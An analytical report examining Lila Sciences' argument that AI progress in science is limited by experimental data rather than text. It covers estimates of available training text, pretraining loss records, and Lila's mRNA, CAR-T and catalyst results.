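# Lila Sciences' argument that experimental data, not text, limits AI in science

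## What Lila Sciences claims

Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds AI models together with automated laboratories. Its leaders argue that AI has nearly used up the human-written text it learns from, and that models will surpass human scientists only if they also learn from experiments, which machines would have to run in very large numbers and across many fields. If so, the progress of AI in science depends on how fast laboratories can produce data, and forecasts based only on computing power will predict that progress too early. But if models that learn mostly from text, mathematics and code can surpass scientists anyway, laboratories would be needed mainly to check the results.

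Lila Sciences began in 2023 in the laboratories of Flagship Pioneering, a biotechnology investor that also produced the vaccine maker Moderna, according to Flagship's *Lila Sciences*. It stayed out of public view until March 2025, when its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, wrote in *Join our mission* that the pursuit of "scientific superintelligence" may be the most important mission in the history of science. Andy Beam, the chief technology officer, has since made much of the technical case. By October 2025 Lila had raised $550 million and reached a valuation of more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*. In June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).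 The round had apparently not closed by 2 December, when Faisal's *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that talks were continuing.

### How models learn, and where a laboratory would come in

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in text from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. This stage needs a very large amount of text, and the supply of human-written text is limited.

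A later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems instead of text. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic checker called the verifier identifies which attempts reached a right answer, and training makes the steps that led there more likely. The verifier may be a proof checker in mathematics or a set of software tests in programming. This stage needs only a problem and a way to check the answer, not a written solution, so the shortage of text limits it less. It works best where the check is quick and strict and uses few resources.

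Lila wants laboratory measurements to serve as verifiers too. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. Lila calls its own laboratories AI Science Factories. If a model proposes a new catalyst, for example, robots make the material and an instrument measures how well it works. The measurement is then used to reward or correct the model, much as a software test would be. The record of the work can also become training text, including the model's reasoning trace, the steps it wrote out to reach its answer.

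Lila's goal is scientific superintelligence. In *The scientific sprint*, an article for IBM, Brodsky quotes von Maltzahn's definition of it as AI that can carry out the scientific method and surpass human intelligence "at every step of the process". A model could calculate better than every physicist, or predict the properties of molecules better than any chemist, and still fall short, because the steps include choosing a question worth asking and deciding what to do with an unexpected answer.

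### How the argument developed

At the launch, Lila's founders spoke more about experiments than about text. Noubar Afeyan, who runs Flagship and chairs Lila, offered the hypothesis that scaling up experimentation would "unlock emergent abilities", according to pharmaphorum's *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m*. Emergent abilities are skills that appear in a system only once it is large enough. Later statements often omit the word "hypothesis".

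In a May 2025 interview for Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*, Beam argued that "internet data is only going to get you so far" and that a model has to do experiments to learn science. He was responding to a hope, which he described as strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, that more of the same training will produce superintelligence and that scientific breakthroughs will follow. He said the newer reasoning models had concentrated on "easy-to-verify domains like math and coding". He also said that a model trained on the entire scientific literature could generate interesting hypotheses, but most would be false, and that access to a laboratory lets a model use the results of experiments to revise its picture of the world and choose the next question.

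Lila still uses text. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) described Lila's AI as trained on academic literature, with laboratories to test the hypotheses it produces. Lila and the general AI companies disagree about whether text, mathematics and code are enough.

By October 2025 Lila had drawn a commercial conclusion from this argument, telling Reuters that leadership in AI for science will depend on owning the largest automated laboratory, and that having the biggest data centre will not be enough. Von Maltzahn had earlier made a milder claim to Brodsky, that the winners will be the companies that run the best experiments at the greatest scale and speed, which would not necessarily require them to own the laboratories.

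In January 2026, the shortage of text became the leading part of Lila's argument. Beam (2026), in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, wrote that the field "has run out of internet data" and needs a new source of tokens that is "evergreen, information-dense, and verifiable". He proposed science as that source, and compared the trillions of tokens Lila had already produced with about 15 trillion for the entire internet. In July 2026, he and Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, Lila's chief science officer for the physical sciences, discussed the same argument on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in the episode *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. The episode notes summarize the thesis as a laboratory that works as an infinite generator of tokens, with nature as the verifier. They put Lila's collection at more than 10 trillion tokens and report Beam's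 view that reasoning traces checked by experiment hardly exist on the internet.

Lila makes two separate arguments, one about the quantity of data and one about the kind. The January 2026 argument, that the field has run out of text, would fail if someone found a vast new store of good prose. The May 2025 argument would still hold, because a larger library would still contain few records of a hypothesis, the experiment that tested it and the revision that followed. Text may also run out while models keep improving through mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers without a laboratory. Lila's recent statements lead with the quantity argument, which is simpler, but the argument about kind looks stronger.

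### Four separate claims

Lila's public statements, and much of the coverage of them, run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. AI has nearly used up the human-written text it can learn from.
2. Nobody can establish new knowledge of nature without testing it by experiment.
3. Models will surpass human scientists only if developers train them on experimental results, at scale and across many fields.
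4. The leader in AI for science will be whoever owns the largest automated laboratory.

Few people dispute the need for experiment. Simulation can replace some tests, but only where someone has already compared it with measurements. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no time or money, so methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, discusses a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in which researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, while a large share of them also reported a growing backlog of untested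 hypotheses.

Even if experiments decide every scientific question, it does not follow that a model must be trained on their results. A chemist can ask a general model (a leading all-purpose model such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) for fifty candidate materials, have any competent laboratory test them, paste the measurements back into the conversation and ask for fifty more. The model uses the measurements to make its next suggestions, but its parameters do not change. General agents already do part of this work. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how the company worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research to run agents in parallel over data from millions of brain cells and look for leads for scientists to follow up.

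Another objection is that biology lacks the right measurements rather than enough data. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, gives the example of a neutrophil, a common white blood cell, chasing bacteria across a dish. The cell continuously senses, acts and corrects itself, but the best available method for studying it records 20,000 variables only once, because it kills the cell. Plesa argues that existing instruments can combine any two of speed, breadth of measurement and keeping the cell alive, but not all three. Repeating today's measurements a million times would then produce a million separate snapshots, not a continuous record of what a cell does. If Plesa is right, experiments are still needed, but better instruments should come before more robots to run experiments "at scale".

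Lila claims that training a model for science requires experimental data, a great deal of it, and from many fields at once. Each of these three requirements could be wrong on its own. Training on experiments might help a model without being indispensable, or a few thousand well-chosen results might provide most of the benefit. A good test would give Lila's model and a general model the same instruments and the same budget for experiments, then count what each finds. An improvement over the same model before its laboratory training would show only that the data helps.

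Lila also does not present experimental data as sufficient. Kenneth Stanley, who leads its work on open-endedness (building systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal), told Tech Brew that solving a given problem is largely separate from having an interesting idea when nobody has posed the problem. He said in 2025 that this kind of creativity does not happen reliably in AI, and the Latent Space notes of July 2026 still describe it as unsolved. By von Maltzahn's definition, Lila could therefore be right about the data and still not reach its goal.

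The claim about ownership is the furthest from the accepted one, as a simple calculation shows. If a laboratory tests *n* hypotheses a day and a fraction *p* of them turn out to be right and useful, it makes about *n* × *p* discoveries a day. The need for experiment means only that *n* cannot be zero. Beam says that most hypotheses from a well-read model will be false, which means that *p* is low, and he expects training on experimental data to raise it. A larger laboratory raises *n*. A laboratory that tests 1,000 hypotheses a day and succeeds with one in 1,000 makes one discovery a day, as does a laboratory that tests 50 a day with a better model and succeeds with one in 50. This is only a sketch, because real experiments and discoveries differ greatly in value, but it shows that a company with a better model could match a rival with twenty times its capacity.

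Lila would presumably reply that *n* raises *p*, because more experiments make a better model and the better model picks better experiments, so the largest laboratory pulls ahead of the rest. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on the claim about training. It also needs a reason why a company must own the laboratory. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s Advanced AI* compares the company's service to cloud computing, which let people start technology firms without building a data centre, and promises the same for research. Customers such as Amazon, whose researchers will use Lila's laboratories under an agreement of December 2026, evidently expect to make discoveries without owning the robots. Lila uses Amazon's cloud service as its main provider of computing, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026). If a company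 can train leading models on somebody else's computers, it might also train them on somebody else's experiments, provided the contract lets it keep the data.

### The bitter lesson

Lila gets from the need for experiments to the need for training at scale mostly by analogy with the history of AI. In a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use ever more computation have, in the long run, beaten systems into which researchers built their own expertise. The lesson is bitter because that expertise was often what the researchers cared about most. One of his examples was chess, where programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs designed around human understanding of the game.

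Lila Sciences' *Our Mission* cites Sutton's essay as the reason for building one general platform instead of many specialised tools. On this view, a company should train a single model on experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science together, rather than write a chemist's rules of thumb into a chemistry program. What the model learns in one field is expected to help in the others. In the Latent Space notes, Beam compares this to programming, saying that models became better at code because they were also trained on Shakespeare and carnitas recipes. He acknowledges the uncertainty, writing, "We are betting that this lesson applies to science itself."

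Other investors have backed companies with related plans. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), Warp Sciences came out of secrecy in October 2026 with $215 million and a plan to train models on experimental data produced by chemists. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer of OpenAI, founded the company with three others. Warp shares Lila's belief in laboratory data but not its commitment to breadth, since Warp is starting with chemistry alone. Reuters reported that Periodic Labs, founded by former Google DeepMind and OpenAI researchers, raised $300 million in September 2025 to build an AI scientist.

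Sutton explained his lesson by the steadily falling cost of computation, which favored methods that could use more of it. Laboratory work has no comparable record of falling costs, which weakens the analogy. Robots can work at night and instruments can improve, but reagents cost money and cells divide at their own rate. Gómez-Bombarelli has his own version of the slogan, which the Latent Space notes call the "bittersweet lesson". In his version, scaling is a roadmap in AI but a filter in materials science, because a material that nobody can manufacture in quantity does not matter, however well it performed in the laboratory.

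## How far models trained on text can go

### How much text there is

Beam wrote in January 2026 that the entire internet comes to about 15 trillion tokens, but he did not explain how he had counted. The most detailed published estimate is far higher. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because all these inputs are uncertain, they ran a simulation over the plausible range of each and got a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

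| Estimate | Trillions of tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, "the entire internet" | about 15 | no method given |
| Villalobos and colleagues, Common Crawl | 130 | a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on |
| Villalobos and colleagues, indexed web | 510 | pages that a search engine lists |
| Villalobos and colleagues, whole web | 3,100 | also pages outside search engines, estimated from how much text internet users upload |

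Most web text is too poor or too repetitive to help a model. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on good text more than once, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary from the institute behind the paper, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

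Beam's figure of 15 trillion tokens looks more like the size of one company's training set than the size of the internet. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Beam later put pretraining collections at 15 to 30 trillion.

The worry that AI developers will run out of text predates Lila's argument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. They have since moved the date to about 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. They changed the estimate because carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated books and papers, and training repeatedly on the same text did less harm than they had assumed. A rough calculation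 gives the same year, since training sets of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, would reach about 330 trillion in 2028.

The text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain" small models, which means training them on far more text than would make the best use of the computing. Developers do this because small models cost less to run. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used up the stock of text by 2025. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models are overtrained by up to that factor. So Beam may be right that the leading companies are close to the end of the text, even though his figure for the internet is much too low. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because those companies keep the size of their training sets secret.

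### What developers can do when the text runs out

The data wall is the point at which progress slows because no more human-written text is left to train on. A standard formula for pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, suggests that the slowdown would be gradual:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became, and researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. If *D* stops growing, the last term stays constant, but a larger model still reduces the middle one. Epoch AI estimated that with *D* fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models would still bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing before they levelled off.

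Training a model repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that gains shrink after about four passes. In the baseline runs of *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), loss on unseen text was lowest at about the sixteenth pass and then rose, so further training made the model worse.

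Rewriting seems to work better. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on just 5 billion tokens of web text. They had that model rewrite the same documents as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations, then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites together. The new model did better than the best model trained on the originals alone, at every size they tried up to 3 billion parameters. Since the rewrites added no outside information, the new model must have learned more from the same documents.

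In a second experiment, they had plenty of natural text and used rewrites by an outside model. With rewrites making up 32% of its training text, the new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that wrote the rewrites, after about a tenth of the training computation. A model can therefore learn from generated text without being limited to the ability of the model that wrote it. Leading models are far larger than any of these, and the experiments do not establish how much larger models gain from generated text.

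Choosing text well also matters. Patel and Han trained small models by combining training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful selection may matter less for large models. They also point out that if data has driven most of the progress and generated text turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of improvement in pretraining would stall.

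Rewriting and selecting text weakens Lila's argument about the quantity of text much more than its argument about the kind of text, because a thousand rewritten versions of a paper about an enzyme contain the same measurement as the original.

### Whether progress has slowed

Outsiders had little direct evidence of how pretraining was going at a leading company until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards a language model as essentially a compressor of data, and thinks later training and tools draw on the intelligence that compression produces. He therefore wants companies to track loss as a common measure of progress.

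Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in a test text. A model that assigned a probability of 50% to every correct token would have a loss of about 0.69.

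OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

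METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models in the record (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR's estimates of this multiple range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

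This is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of text were now holding pretraining back. The earlier record is more favorable to Lila. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's pretraining had therefore been nearly flat for some time when Beam was saying in 2025 that internet data would take AI only so far.

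The flat stretch may have had a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. That fits gw's explanation and counts against a data wall, since two companies using much the same public text should have hit it at about the same time.

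The measurement may also be unreliable, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons if the company did not correct for it. The record also does not separate the possible causes of the fall, such as larger models, better training methods, generated text and better selection. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing used, which would help distinguish the effect of better methods from that of more computing.

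Loss also misses a good deal of what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise on problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Models therefore improved a great deal in the years when pretraining barely improved. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break in 2026 but two broad indices of capability do not, and researchers at METR can so far offer only a tentative explanation.

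The record is even weaker evidence about laboratory science, because it shows only that models have become better at predicting OpenAI's code. A model could predict every line of a program that runs a pipetting robot and still be wrong about whether the protein in the tube will fold.

### Discoveries that need no new measurements

Mathematics shows most clearly how far a model can go without a laboratory. According to Techkoll, OpenAI said in early December 2026 that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which had been open for decades. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be matched to the sphere smoothly, without creases. The answer follows from definitions mathematicians had already written down, so no instrument could have helped to find it. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%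 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Mathematics suits models trained on text for two separate reasons. Answers can be checked quickly and with little effort, which reinforcement learning depends on, and the problem itself contains all the information needed to solve it. Many questions in biology don't contain that information. Whether a molecule will poison liver cells, for example, depends on facts about those cells that perhaps no one has recorded, and reasoning cannot supply them. Theoretical physics falls in between, because a calculation can establish what follows from a theory, but it takes experiments to find out whether the theory is true.

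This evidence rules out the broadest version of Lila's position, that AI has to run experiments to discover anything new. It barely weakens the narrower version, which covers only the laboratory sciences.

### Hypotheses from published biology

Many published findings have never been put together, and connecting them is a task that falls between mathematics and laboratory work. A model trained on text from many fields may find a connection that specialists in separate fields have missed, which a fairly small experiment can then test.

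In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a set of AI agents of the same name from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Robin runs on general models. The researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin used the literature to propose helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested existing drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments and Robin analyzed the data. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which doctors already use against glaucoma, increased this clearing in cultured cells. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible mechanism.

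The result was in cells in a dish, so it is a long way from a treatment, but it does show a model using published text to form a useful hypothesis that an experiment then supported. The conditions were favorable, because ripasudil already existed and other researchers had published a good deal on how drugs of its type act. Much of the laboratory work behind the discovery had therefore been done years before, which is not the case for a newly designed material.

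### General models in the laboratory

In a study published in February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They gave it the task of reducing the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins with the machinery of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The cost depends on the mixture of ingredients, which interact in ways that are hard to predict.

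GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best of them cut the cost of making the protein to 40% below the previous best result. People still handled reagents and improved the laboratory procedures, and the study covered only one protein.

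In the study, GPT-5 needed experiments to determine which mixtures would work, but it did not need prior training on laboratory data to use the measurements it received between rounds. It is less certain how much its knowledge contributed, because an ordinary optimization program given the same 36,000 tests might have found much of the same saving.

Anthropic reports a result from far fewer tests, in which its model Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules meant to bind tightly to target proteins. Half were hits, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical protein design project (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). If each design had a 15% chance, six or more hits out of 12 would happen only about once in 200 attempts, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. The choice of targets might explain it better, since some proteins are much easier to bind than others.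 With only 12 designs, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Anthropic opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026, where robots run by its Claude models will automate some of the work. The company says the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically" and has not announced its projects. Anthropic has also developed a protocol that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, detect errors in an experiment and write the scripts that coordinate several instruments. This suggests that one purpose of the laboratory is to make a general model useful in any laboratory, not only Anthropic's.

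Google's work comes closer to Lila's approach. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published by Google Research in October 2026, describes agents and laboratory robots that design molecules in repeated cycles, using the results of each round to guide the next. They found proteins that bind to cancer targets at single-digit nanomolar concentrations, tightly enough to be of interest for drugs. Google presents the work as building blocks for autonomous laboratories. Its diagram of the cycle places a model between the laboratory and the agent, so the measurements may well be used to train a specialized model while a general one directs the search. If so, training on experimental data helps, but the data comes from the problem at hand rather than from a corpus that spans the sciences.

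Lila would probably answer that all these systems start at a disadvantage. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, von Maltzahn holds that models cannot truly understand science until they design, run and learn from real experiments. Beam argues more specifically that experimentally checked reasoning is scarce online. A published paper usually presents the route that worked and leaves out those that failed, so a model trained on papers has the same gap in its training data. It may propose what a well-read newcomer would, and need many rounds of testing to rule out ideas that an experienced chemist would reject at once.

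This argument is reasonable, and none of the results above refutes it. But it implies only that a model with Lila's training should need fewer experiments to reach the same result, which is a weaker claim than that general models cannot reach it. The difference could also shrink, because every experiment that a general model directs produces a record of a hypothesis, a test and a result, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train on these records where they have the rights.

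## How Lila turns experiments into training data

Lila adds experimental data to what a model has already learned from text. The company does no pretraining of its own. It starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and trains it further on the results of experiments. It often uses NVIDIA's Nemotron, which by Beam's estimate in the Latent Space interview had already been trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Beam said Lila had gotten something like a billion dollars' worth of computing from open-weight models, and he called them a good "base camp" because they were trained on the internet and much of the scientific literature. If someone releases a better open-weight model, Lila can start from that one instead.

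### The training loop

Suppose Lila wants a catalyst for splitting water that contains no rare metals. The loop then runs roughly as follows.

1. The model reasons in writing about the problem, drawing on what it learned in pretraining and on papers it looks up.
2. It calls software, such as a simulator or a program that predicts molecular structures, to narrow the list of candidates.
3. It calls laboratory instruments in much the same way. Robots, or people where that is easier, make the candidates and measure them.
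4. The measurements come back to the model, which revises its ideas and proposes another batch.
5. Lila uses the measurements as rewards to train the model further.

In the fourth step, the model learns as GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's laboratory, by reading results while its parameters stay fixed. Only the fifth step changes them, and Lila's claim about training depends on it. Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026) calls the whole process "scientific self-play", by analogy with programs that became strong at board games by playing against themselves.

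A game-playing program can play millions of games overnight, while some of Lila's experiments take days or weeks. Beam described two ways to handle the delay. Lila could let one model work on many problems and wait until it has enough results to train on. Or it could train several expert models in parallel, each at the pace of its own field, and then teach a central model to imitate them. He considers the second approach more efficient. Lila has also built about 1,000 practice environments, some from its own data and some from data it collected elsewhere. When Lila already knows the result of an experiment, the model can attempt the problem repeatedly without occupying a robot.

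Failed experiments are also useful training data. Gómez-Bombarelli said that when a promising candidate fails, the scientist is disappointed but the model's uncertainty falls a lot. This is an advantage over training on papers, which mostly leave out failures.

### What the 10 trillion tokens contain

Beam described Lila's 10 trillion tokens as a mix of English, calls to tools and feedback from experiments that the model produced while working through problems. Most of the tokens are not measurements, and they do not include bulk downloads of gene or protein databases. In January 2026, Beam had described a collection then in the trillions more broadly as "reasoning and data tokens", so the two totals may not count the same things.

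Lila reported in August 2026 that it had tested more than 950,000 sequences of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Dividing the collection's 10 trillion tokens by 950,000 gives about 10 million tokens per sequence, or nearly 8 million English words. This is only a rough illustration, because the tokens also cover chemistry and materials, and Lila has not given a total number of measurements. But it suggests that most of the collection is writing about experiments.

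Writing more about a measurement cannot add to what the measurement revealed. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data processing inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *X* is a fact about nature, *Y* is a measurement of it, and *Z* is any text that a model writes using only *Y*. *I* is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. *Z* may also contain things the model already knew about *X*, but those are not new.

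Suppose each mRNA test gave a single number, precise enough to distinguish about 1,000 values. Each test would then provide about 10 bits of information, so 950,000 tests would yield at most 9.5 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes. At four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, over 30 million times as much. Lila surely records more than one number per test, and images and X-ray patterns hold far more, but the new information is probably still a tiny part of the total.

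That small part could still be very valuable, because nobody else has it. The surrounding text may also help, as rewritten web pages helped a model learn more from the same documents. But the comparison with pretraining is weak. Beam said that new abilities emerge at about the size of a pretraining collection, so he is confident that trillions of scientific tokens are enough. Pretraining text comes from many people writing about different things, while most of Lila's tokens come from models working on Lila's problems. Beam accepts that tokens differ in value. He agreed with his interviewers that another human genome would teach a model little, because it is nearly the same as the genomes the model has already seen.

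### The results so far

Lila's most detailed results are in mRNA. Enzymes in the cell usually destroy these molecules within minutes or hours, which limits how much protein an mRNA medicine can produce. According to Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), the model redesigned both the part of the molecule that encodes the protein and the regions on either side, which affect how fast the cell reads the message and how long it lasts. One design encoded erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. On day 15, the design was producing as much protein as the benchmark mRNA had on day 2. In human cells, Lila's designs for five other proteins also lasted substantially longer than the comparison sequences.

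Those comparisons used published sequences, including some from large drug companies, which may have better ones they have not disclosed. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary with two Lila employees among its authors, goes further and says that Lila's mRNA therapies "outperform existing commercial candidates". Lila's own account supports only the narrower claim about published sequences.

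Lila then used its mRNA in a form of CAR-T therapy. CAR-T gives a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, a receptor that makes them attack chosen targets. Doctors normally remove the cells, engineer them and return them. Lila instead packed mRNA for the receptor into tiny fat particles that deliver it to T cells inside the body. The targets were B cells, which cause some blood cancers and autoimmune diseases. Three scientists with no background in CAR-T had designs in cell culture within two weeks, then tested them in mice and later in non-human primates. The whole project took less than six months and, by Lila's estimate, cost a tenth of the usual amount.

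In the primates, B cells fell to nearly zero by day 4. The article says they stayed that low until day 14, but its description of the chart says they stayed near zero only until day 7 and were back to 45% of their starting level by day 14, compared with 146% for the comparison therapy. The chart description is safer to rely on because it is more specific, and it still shows a large advantage. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the article doesn't say how many animals were in each group, and such studies often use only a few.

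Lila says its collection of tested mRNA sequences grew about 17-fold in 12 months. If those months ended around August 2026, when the article appeared, Lila had tested only about 56,000 sequences a year earlier. By then its scientists were already making very stable mRNA reliably, which is why the CAR-T project began in July 2025. So 6% of today's data was apparently enough to develop the ability behind Lila's best-known result. Tens of thousands of tests are still far more than most laboratories could run. The later data may also have improved the designs, but Lila has not published a chart of performance against the number of sequences tested, which would show by how much.

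There is less public evidence on catalysts. The best catalysts for the oxygen-producing half of water splitting contain iridium or ruthenium, two scarce platinum-group metals. Latitude Media reported that Lila found a catalyst without iridium within a couple of months of starting its autonomous laboratory. The company later excluded ruthenium as well. Gómez-Bombarelli said that after two or three rounds of experiments, the model began to combine ideas and elements in ways he would not have. A colleague who had published 40 papers on the subject thought some of the suggestions were stupid, but those suggestions became the best catalysts of this kind that Lila has made.

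Neither account reports how much energy the catalysts waste or how long they last, and "best" means only the best of Lila's own catalysts. Other methods have also produced alternatives to iridium. *Evolution-Capable AI Promotes Green Hydrogen Production Using More Abundant Chemical Elements* (2023) describes how NIMS, a Japanese institute, used a much narrower AI technique to find high-performance electrodes free of platinum-group metals. Toyota Research Institute and Northwestern University screened huge libraries of nanoparticles and found a catalyst that matches iridium at a fraction of the cost, although it contains ruthenium.

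Lila's main example of transfer between fields concerns metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Gómez-Bombarelli said that the chemistry its models had learned from drug discovery carried over to these materials. This is plausible because the frameworks consist of metals joined by organic molecules, which drug chemists study, but that overlap also makes it an easy case. Transfer from catalysts to CAR-T would be better evidence for a general science of experiments. Lila has not looked inside the model to see whether insights from one field affect its work in another, and it did not say how many experiments the transfer saved.

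### Whether laboratory data makes the difference

Sri Kosuri of the biotechnology company Octant Bio has asked what the business model is for machine learning in drug discovery, since a company needs data to train a model but may not need the model once it has the data. Beam replied that the objection holds within a single narrow field. He is betting that training across many fields reduces the data each one needs, sometimes to zero if a new field is similar enough to the earlier ones.

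A simpler answer does not depend on breadth. A stretch of mRNA 50 letters long has 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences, and no laboratory will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. A model is useful if it can predict which untested sequences are worth making. But a specialized model trained on mRNA alone might do that well, so Lila needs Beam's answer to justify working on everything at once.

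Lila says its internal tests support this view. Beam said the general model often beats models trained for one field when both have the same number of examples from that field. Gómez-Bombarelli said that Lila's retrained model, with access to tools, typically "demolishes" the alternatives, which include leading general models used "right out of the box". Beam added that Lila's model has this advantage even though it is smaller than those leading models.

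These statements leave several explanations open. Lila's model may have better tools, or may simply have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. To isolate the effect of laboratory data, Lila could start from one copy of Nemotron and make several versions of it:

| Version | Further training | What a comparison with the full version would test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Lila's measurements from many fields | – |
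| Tools only | none | whether further training helps at all |
| No new experiments | the same amount, with rewards from simulators and published data | whether new measurements are necessary |
| Shuffled | the same experiments, with their results randomly swapped | whether the model learns from the results or only from the practice |
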